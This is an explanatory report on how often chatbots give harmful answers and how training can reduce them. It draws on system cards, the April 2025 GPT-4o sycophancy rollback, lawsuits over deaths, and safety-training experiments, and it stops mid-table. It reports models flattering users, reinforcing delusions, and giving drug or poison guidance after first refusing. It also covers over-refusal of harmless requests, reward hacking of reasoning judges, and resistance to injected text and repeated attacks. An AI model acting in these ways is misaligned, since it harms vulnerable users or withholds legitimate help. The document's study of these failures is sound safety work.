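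The trend did not continue with Claude Mythos Preview, which gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points fewer than Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card. The tests had also changed, with a new category for illegal drugs. In long conversations about self-harm, the new model scored 94% and an earlier one 64%, a difference that *Section 8* attributes to updated graders. A grading effect of that size is a good reason not to compare rates across system cards.

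Detecting small differences between rates also takes large samples. To distinguish a harmful rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3%, a tester needs roughly 20,000 answers from each model, and more if many of them are repeated answers to the same prompts.

Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as about as harmless as Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest rates of mistaken refusal of any recent model. Opus 5 did better when the tests included the instructions that Anthropic's chat service places before every conversation, so the same model can have different rates in different products. On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

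OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's earlier tests had become too easy to show progress, so it built new ones around real conversations in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Some tests use whole conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The system card reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

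OpenAI also tests the model against repeated attacks and counts it as passing only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This measures what (1 − p)^n is meant to predict, without assuming that the attempts are independent. In a separate test, the model read text from outside sources that was meant to divert it from its user's request. The share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At a failure rate of 0.21%, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed.

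Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, relays the company's claim that the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology are as robust as before and block fewer legitimate requests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) puts the reduction at about 55%. Anthropic can vary these safeguards between products, since Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer of them. The rate at which the safeguards block requests is therefore a separate measure from the rate at which the model itself refuses.

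Such models are harder to measure independently. TecAdmin also reports that Anthropic tells developers who use Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature setting, and that the model's reasoning can't be turned off. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare greedy and sampled answers. However, OpenAI says that external groups took part in its attempts to defeat Astra's safeguards, and it ran some tests with Gray Swan, which specialises in automated attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped fund the study by Angell and colleagues at New York University and Columbia, but the study's detailed counts cover only open models that don't reason before answering.

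### From test rates to harms per day

The 0.22% rate of harmful answers published for Opus 4.5 applies only to harmful requests like those in the test. Estimating how many harmful answers a service gives therefore requires knowing how often its users make such requests. If a service receives a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 is of that kind, the rate implies 220 harmful answers a day. If one in a million is, it implies about two. Applying the rate to all billion requests would wrongly give 2.2 million.

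OpenAI warns that the error rates in its difficult tests don't represent average use. It also runs those tests without the public service's filters, which would block some of the harmful answers. Other differences raise the rate of harmful answers in real use. Users rephrase and try again, and they have long conversations, sometimes while in distress, that single-question tests don't capture.

An answer that a judge labels harmful may do no harm, for instance because the user already knew the information or was only curious, and an answer that looks harmless by itself can do damage if it confirms a delusion. Estimating the number of harms per day from a count of harmful answers would also require an estimate of how often such answers lead to injury or loss.

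Developers could avoid the problem of unrepresentative prompts by randomly sampling real conversations, which they have access to. The judge's errors would then be the main obstacle. If a billion requests a day produced 220 harmful answers and the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag about 100,000 safe answers a day, more than 450 for every harmful answer.

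## Reported incidents and lawsuits

Harmful answers also become public when a company admits a fault, a user publishes a screenshot or a family sues. These reports cover what tests usually leave out, such as months of conversation with one distressed person. But they come from people with something at stake, and outsiders can rarely check them against the model. The most informative incident is one that the developer investigated.

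### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The reward that OpenAI uses to train each update combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

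OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in the weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one, and the base model gives both equally often. The table shows what the optimal model would do at β = 0.1.

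| Weight of the thumbs signal | Lead of the honest answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 12% |
| 30% | −0.2 | 88% |

The first ten points of weight make almost no visible difference, but the last ten turn an occasional fault into the model's normal behaviour. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but may have been enough to cause the problem when combined.

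OpenAI had tested the update before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The automated test results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

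The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a reward overrates agreement because users like it, a trial that measures what users like will have the same error. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on user approval or on anyone having anticipated sycophancy.

OpenAI watched the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday that it was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT places before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release.

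This incident supports the wrong-reward explanation better than any other in a deployed chatbot. The shift showed up across ordinary conversations, which training covers best, so it can't be an accident of sampling. But the explanation is OpenAI's own, it is hedged, and the company did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the weight of the new signal may have mattered more than the fact that it was new.

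### Two incidents with other explanations

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and attributed the posts to a change in the instructions that its software gave the model before each reply. For about 16 hours, these had included directions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said the underlying language model had not changed.

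If xAI's explanation is right, preference training did not cause the posts, but it did not prevent them either. The same model can give decent or vile replies depending on its instructions. The remedy alone doesn't identify the cause, because OpenAI also used new instructions to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, which it traced mainly to the reward. The evidence for xAI's explanation is the timing. The company says the trouble began with the change, but outsiders have only its word that nothing else had changed.

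In an earlier incident, in November 2024, Google's Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with coursework about older people when it produced an abusive message telling him to die. Google replied that language models sometimes give nonsensical answers, that this one broke its rules, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The message was fluent and coherent, however. The student's questions were harmless, so it may have been a very unlikely random output, but the mix of earlier answers and pasted questions may also have been unlike anything in training. One published transcript isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

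### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with its GPT-4o model. His parents allege that ChatGPT cut him off from the people close to him and gave him instructions and encouragement, and that OpenAI failed to warn families of dangers it knew about.

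OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company, in its answer to the court, attributes the harm to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" and points to its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm. OpenAI also says that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

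The public record consists mostly of passages that one side or the other selected. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes the chats selectively and says that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, which left the court to decide what to make public.

The withdrawn update can't explain this case, because Adam died two weeks before its release. Training probably covered self-harm to some extent, since according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. But the training may have missed conversations this long, or rewarded a warm and affirming tone when the model should have pushed back. A third possible cause is chance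 in sampling, which is the least plausible of the three if the family's description of months of harmful replies is accurate. Choosing between the other two would require the full transcripts and the reward model's scores.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on the merits in Raine.

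Eight of the twelve cases come from the original petition, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of those as wrongful-death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. According to the petition, all eight involved the same version of ChatGPT. It alleges that "heightened sycophancy", human-like mannerisms and a memory that stores intimate details together made users dependent on the chatbot. Only some of these complaints concern preference training. Memory is part of the product around the model, and a developer can add or remove it without retraining anything.

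### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT first directs a user to a suicide hotline, but after many messages over a long time gives an answer that violates the safeguards. The company did not say that this had happened to Adam Raine. It also said that the separate classifiers that block answers had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked.

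Long conversations would produce more failures even without degradation, because they contain more replies. If each reply had a 0.1% risk of being harmful, about 1% of 10-reply conversations would include a harmful reply, compared with about 18% of 200-reply conversations. Degradation means that the risk per reply also rises. If the risk were 0.1% for the first hundred replies and 1% for the next hundred, about 67% of 200-reply conversations would include a harmful reply. A rise in the risk per reply suggests that training did not cover long conversations well enough. OpenAI described this kind of degradation but did not publish the risk per reply, which would show how large the effect is.

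There are good reasons to expect degradation in long conversations. People who compare answers for training usually see a short exchange, while a long conversation contains many of the model's own earlier replies, which influence what it writes next. In the framework of Wolf and colleagues, earlier refusals make another refusal more likely, and earlier concessions make it less likely.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable on a test of long conversations chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. A score above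 95% can't improve by half, so the later test must have been harder or scored differently. Without the starting score, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The later changes also addressed risks spread across separate conversations. A second model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT receives them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

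A newer lawsuit concerns events after the October 2025 changes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias Habib died by suicide in April 2026, after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His parents allege that the chatbot presented suicide in a harmful way despite knowing his age, and that nobody alerted them after he asked it directly about ending his life. LBCI does not name the model. If the account is accurate, the October changes did not prevent every failure of this kind. But the complaint about alerts concerns the service around the model rather than the model's replies, and a conversation that moves gradually from Stoicism to despair may contain no single reply that a rater would mark as harmful.

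### A refusal followed by an answer

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose. His mother and stepfather sued OpenAI in a California state court on May 12, 2026. *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (Field, 2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT coached him to combine two drugs without telling him that the mixture would probably kill him. They name GPT-4o in the complaint and argue that the model presented itself as a reliable source of medical guidance.

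OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Nelson used is no longer available. It told Scripps News that the chatbot had first replied that it could not give information or guidance on substance abuse. The company doesn't dispute that the chatbot gave such guidance after further prompts. The court must decide whether that guidance caused the death, and no ruling appears to be public.

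Testers who asked one question and recorded one reply would have counted this model as safe on the subject. The refusal also shows that the model could recognise the subject as one to decline. What happened next has several possible explanations. Nelson may have repeated much the same request until sampling produced a different result. He may have worded it in a way that training covered less well, as may have happened with the riskiest paraphrases in the tests by Angell and colleagues. Or the reward model may have scored helpful replies higher once a question sounded like a request to relieve an unpleasant symptom, which is how the complaint describes part of the exchange. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version Nelson used and they have no access to its reward model.

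### Suits over violence

James Gates, who works in cybersecurity in North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his complaint among those filed on October 14, 2026, but news reports in early November described it as newly filed. Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*, which relays reports from other outlets, identifies the model as GPT-4o and dates the conversations from around April 2025 to at least September. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days of its release, so that version could have been in use for only a small part of this period.

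Police charged a woman with the attempted murder of her husband in October 2025, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. No charges against her are pending, and no court has found that a poisoning took place. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that her lawyer did not immediately respond to questions. OpenAI said that safety is a top priority and that it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement.

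If the screenshots in the complaint are genuine and complete, they are relevant here whatever happened in the house. They allegedly show the chatbot giving information about a poison to someone who said she feared her husband might use it on her. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the reply began by saying that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". A frightened person might honestly ask how to recognise a poison, so a model that always refused would fail some people in danger. But the model has no means of checking a user's motives, so its approval of them is hard to justify. A reward for agreeableness would encourage such approval, but users could also elicit it by describing their purpose in a reassuring way, and the screenshots can't show which mattered more.

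Two other suits concern the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. Both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including, according to his estate's suit, the belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate's suit is one of the twelve coordinated cases. His estate's suit is in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it because of the parallel state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge allowed it to continue on April 13, 2026, because the claims in the two cases were not similar enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to either death.

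Some cases are mainly about what OpenAI should have done with what it knew. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn. On November 18, 2026, it made a related argument in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, telling a federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to report credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). These arguments concern the monitoring of accounts, and a company could have that duty even if its model refused every request. The same is true of an April 2026 order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged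 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

### Suits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, support for delusions and poor tax advice. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

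The states coordinated the eight October suits, using the same lawyers and large identical passages, so the suits are not independent findings. Their main accusation concerns what OpenAI told consumers and bears only indirectly on training. A state could win by showing that the company promised more than it could deliver, without establishing why a particular answer went wrong.

One of the accusations concerns training. The states present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI has described the sycophancy of its April 2025 update as accidental. Rewarding answers that users like can produce flattery whether or not anyone wanted it, so the behaviour alone can't settle the question, though internal records of what the company knew and when could settle it.

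### Questions the courts have not answered

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an answer from ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The known rulings concern where and when the cases proceed, and one user's account. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several questions that courts must answer first, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether free-speech law protects its output, and whether the usual tests for defective design can apply to a language model.

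How much courts examine preference training will depend on whether they treat chatbots as products and chatbot output as protected speech. Product liability law applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If judges accept that description, the product claims fail and courts may not need to examine what the reward favoured. In a case against Character.AI, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features, and it was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. A court that took the same view of ChatGPT would have reason to look at how OpenAI built its reward and what its tests showed.

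### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often users show signs of severe distress.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning counts users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of it. It does not measure how the model replied, and most of those replies may have been good. The figure for messages is broader because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The petition in the coordinated cases cites more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.15% of that is about a million people a week.

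The estimate is uncertain because the signs are rare and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If 0.05% of users showed such signs, and OpenAI's system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, it would flag 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of those would be false alarms. The true figure could also be higher if the system misses many people who express themselves indirectly.

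OpenAI also reports that the share of replies on self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards had dropped by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the original rate in real use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, the new version of GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to the million users, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. The standards also leave room for judgement, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71–77% of the time.

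### What a case report can establish

A single authentic transcript proves that a model can give a harmful answer, which refutes any claim that it is safe on every prompt. Transcripts also show how failures develop. For example, a model may refuse at first and then comply after a few more prompts, or it may move from supporting a user to agreeing with them over several months.

Lawsuits are very little evidence of how often models give harmful replies. If a million users a week discuss suicidal plans, a rate of one harmful reply per 100,000 users would affect ten people a week, and a rate of one per 1,000 would affect a thousand. Either rate could result in a few dozen lawsuits, because most people who receive a harmful reply don't sue, and many may never recognise it as harmful. Lawsuits also leave out conversations that helped, such as one that persuaded a user to call a friend. Rates measured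 in tests have faults too, but they are calculated from a known number of answers.

Whether a conversation caused a death is a separate question from why the model replied as it did. Among a million people a week who mention suicidal plans, some would die even if every reply were ideal, so a death after a harmful conversation doesn't by itself show that the conversation caused it. A court can weigh the messages against the rest of the person's life, which no benchmark does. Explaining why the model gave its replies requires records that only OpenAI is likely to have. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases expect to obtain terabytes of data from the company, which could let outsiders test for the first time whether the reward favoured the disputed replies.

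## Experiments on reducing harmful answers further

Researchers can retrain a chatbot with only one thing changed. They have tried to make harmful answers rarer than ordinary preference training does by changing the objective, the training data or the system around the model. Each change can also have drawbacks, such as less useful answers or more mistaken refusals.

### Searching for low-reward answers

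Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers an answer's probability directly only when the model happens to produce that answer. As harmful answers become rarer, training encounters fewer of them and the pressure against them fades. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that deliberately looks for such answers. Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction

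average over π of (r(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y) − α × average over σ of ∇ log π(y)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above a baseline b and lowers the probability of the rest. The second term lowers the probability of all answers drawn from a different distribution, σ. The number α sets the strength of the second term, and setting α to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

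The distribution σ favours answers that score badly but that the model might still give:

σ(y) = π(y) × exp(−c × r(y)) / Z

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with a reward of −4 one time in a million, and otherwise gives a safe answer with a reward of 2. Ordinary training would sample the harmful answer at about that rate. If answers were drawn from σ instead, 14% would be harmful when c is 2, and 98.5% when c is 3.

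Nobody can sample from σ directly, so RePULSe trains a second language model to produce low-reward answers and weights them to correct for the difference between that model's distribution and σ. Angell and colleagues used the same technique, importance sampling, to measure rare failures. On average, the second term has the same effect as subtracting α × exp(−c × r(y)) / Z from the reward, so ordinary training with that altered reward would make the same updates if it could draw unlimited samples. RePULSe's advantage is that it finds the rare low-reward answers. The altered reward is still finite, so with a KL penalty a harmful answer keeps a probability above zero.

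In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on a single prompt, "This man is a", and limited its answers to two tokens so that they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced this probability quickly at first, then made almost no further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

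The team then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. Every method used the same total number of samples, but RePULSe needs two sets per step, so it made half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (after the KL penalty) and the share of very low-scoring answers. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where such answers were already rare.

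RePULSe's advantage depended on a strong KL penalty, with β at 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. With weaker penalties, ordinary methods that used the same number of samples did much better, because they were still improving and benefited from the extra updates. Since developers often set β far lower, RePULSe might not be worth the extra computation in a typical training run.

The tests also could not confirm very low rates of bad answers. For the 135-million-parameter model, the team drew five answers to each of 10,000 new prompts. Even if all 50,000 answers had been acceptable, the upper limit on the rate under the 3/n rule would be 0.006%, or 60 in a million. In a separate test, the team drew 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. RePULSe appeared to reduce the number of prompts that produced at least one bad answer, but ten prompts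 are too few for a precise estimate.

RePULSe addresses failures due to sampling, where a bad answer is rare and the reward model correctly gives it a low score. It does nothing about harmful answers that the reward model scores highly. The experiments with the two larger models couldn't reveal this weakness, because they used the same reward model for training and for determining which answers counted as bad. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the second language model is a risk, because a capable model trained to find harmful answers could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

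### Constraints on every training example

A model can meet a safety requirement on average and still fail every time on a few prompts. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) impose the requirement on each training example rather than on the average.

Their safety experiment trains a model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one, subject to two constraints. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe training prompt and below another for every safe one. Each example's weight in the loss rises while the model violates that example's constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. Training with an average constraint uses a single weight for all examples, so raising it for difficult prompts also raises it for easy ones.

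The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model this way. It refused all the unsafe prompts held back from training, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. The win rate fell by 9% for models that reached the same refusal rate through average constraints or other methods. The next table shows results on a second set of unsafe prompts, along with the KL divergence from the helpful model on ordinary instructions.

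| Training method | Answers judged harmless | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety penalty | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average constraint, looser | 53% | 0.37 |
| Average constraint, tighter | 78% | 5 |
| Constraint on every example | 96% | 0.2 |

Some of these results varied a lot between runs, by about 30 percentage points for the tighter average constraint, so the large gap in divergence is better evidence than the exact percentages. That gap suggests that most of the damage to helpfulness under an average constraint comes from needless pressure on prompts the model already handles well.

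The remaining 4% shows that perfect refusal on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee harmless answers on another, although the classifier may have mislabeled some answers. The constraints apply only to the training examples. They help with rare or difficult prompts that training covered poorly, but Hounie and colleagues don't prove how well the constraints carry over to new prompts. They also used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so it is unclear how the method would work with reinforcement learning.

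### A safer reference model

The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a base model that often gives harmful answers starts at a disadvantage. E-RLHF, a method from Su and colleagues, changes this starting point. For a harmful prompt, the KL penalty compares the trained model's answers to the original prompt with the base model's answers to a safer version. The simplest way to make the prompt safer is to add an instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards. Harmless prompts stay unchanged.

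In the earlier worked example, the base model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. If the added instruction reduced this to 2% and left the other answers in their original proportions, the optimal model at β = 1 would give the harmful answer about 66 times in a million instead of 812. Su and colleagues describe the aim as changing which answers are possible, but in a softmax model the harmful answer remains possible and only becomes less likely.

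They tested the idea with DPO, using GPT-3.5 to identify the harmful prompts in the training data. On plainly worded requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, the model gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time before preference training, 27.5% after ordinary DPO and 23.5% after the modified version. Averaged over these requests and ten sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the rate was 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the model scored 6.3 out of 10 before preference training, 6.8 after ordinary DPO and 6.6 after the modified version.

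The change requires few resources, but the modified model still complied with almost a quarter of the plain requests. The team used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these failures. Adding the instruction to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method depends on identifying harmful prompts correctly during training.

### Averaging several reward models

A more reliable reward would address a cause of harmful answers that a safer reference model does not. Developers can train several reward models, then average their scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. All three approaches reduce over-optimisation if the reward models make different mistakes.

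In the earlier example of over-optimisation, a flattering answer has a true reward of −4 but the reward model gives it 3, while a good answer scores 2. If only one of five reward models makes this mistake, the flattering answer's average score is −2.6, and training almost eliminates it. If all five make it, the average is still 3, so the extra models don't help.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) found that using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-N sampling. With PPO, a small KL penalty was also needed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when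 they differed only in fine-tuning. Both studies measured the quality of answers, so they don't show how much an ensemble would reduce the rate of dangerous ones. Ensembles also require more computation, since several models must score every training answer.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

Safety training often changes little in a model's answers beyond the first few words. Qi and colleagues tried to extend its effect with 256 training examples that each combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to reproduce its original answers to harmless instructions.

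They applied this training to Llama 2 7B Chat and again measured how often it continued a harmful answer that was already under way.

| Tokens of the harmful answer already written | Harmful results before | Harmful results after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This test doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the more likely side effect of training a model to stop partway through an answer.

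The new model also diverged much more from the pretrained model at later tokens, which supports the explanation that its safety training was deeper. But the original chat model had received no extra safety training, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from practising recovery and how much from additional refusals.

Recovery training also helps with sampling failures. It covers positions in an answer that ordinary training rarely reaches, which makes an unlucky first token less dangerous. When the team varied decoding settings such as temperature, recovery training reduced the rate of harmful results on one benchmark from 54.9% to 11.3%. Prompts optimised to defeat the safeguards still succeeded 18–19% of the time, down from 37–66%.

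### Reasoning about the request

A model that writes out its reasoning can consider a request before it starts to answer. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI train models to do this using written safety rules. First, a model receives the rules along with a request and writes reasoning that applies them. A judge selects good examples, and the researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train a model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the rules.

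OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 resisted attempts to defeat its safeguards better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in much more than safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. The method mainly targets unfamiliar requests, because a model can apply a rule to cases unlike any in its training. If a rule is wrong, the model will also apply it more reliably.

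*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar approach directly with ordinary reinforcement learning. It replaces a single reward for safe responses with four. A judge checks whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice.

The method also tries to protect the model's ability to solve maths and coding problems. Let g_s be the gradient that improves safety and g_r the one that improves problem-solving. When they conflict, meaning that g_s·g_r is negative, training replaces g_s with

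g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

If g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the safety step would undo some of the progress in the second direction. The corrected step, (3, 0), keeps the safety gain and removes the conflict. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps.

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with this method and compared it with versions trained using a single safety reward. Its average safety score was 92.8, compared with 83.5 for PPO and 78.7 for GRPO, though the improvement was uneven.

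| Safety measure | PPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to plain harmful requests | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Answers to disguised harmful requests | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| XSTest | 78.0 | 90.5 |
| Safety of the reasoning | 46.0 | 77.9 |

Nearly three-quarters of SAVeR²'s lead over PPO comes from two of the eight scores in the average, and both depend on the quality of the reasoning. SAVeR² rewards that reasoning directly, so the model may partly have learned to write what a judge scores highly. OpenAI hid the reasoning from its judge during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. Removing the reward for harmless content also hurt SAVeR² far more than removing the reward for safety reasoning. The average score on harmful requests from StrongREJECT fell from 99.6 to 78.2 without the harmlessness reward and to 93.7 without the reasoning reward.

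SAVeR² also refused many more harmless requests. Across three tests, the starting model refused 4.7% of them and SAVeR² refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when its training included harmless requests that look dangerous. The headline safety score of 92.8 seems to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the scores reported with it exactly match that version's on the benchmarks where both versions were tested. Adding the harmless requests lowered the average on two safety benchmarks from 99.0 to 96.1, which seems a small loss compared with halving the mistaken refusals.

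The main comparisons of per-sample constraints, E-RLHF, recovery training and SAVeR² don't include thousands of answers to each prompt. Any of these methods could therefore make common failures rarer without reducing failures that occur once in 10,000 answers, and the published rates would not show it.

### From refusals to safe completions

Over-refusal results partly from treating every request as something to either answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a change introduced with GPT-5, in which training judges whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request should be refused. The reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety.

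For example, a user asks how burglars open a common type of lock. The scores in this table are invented, and the base model gives each answer equally often.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
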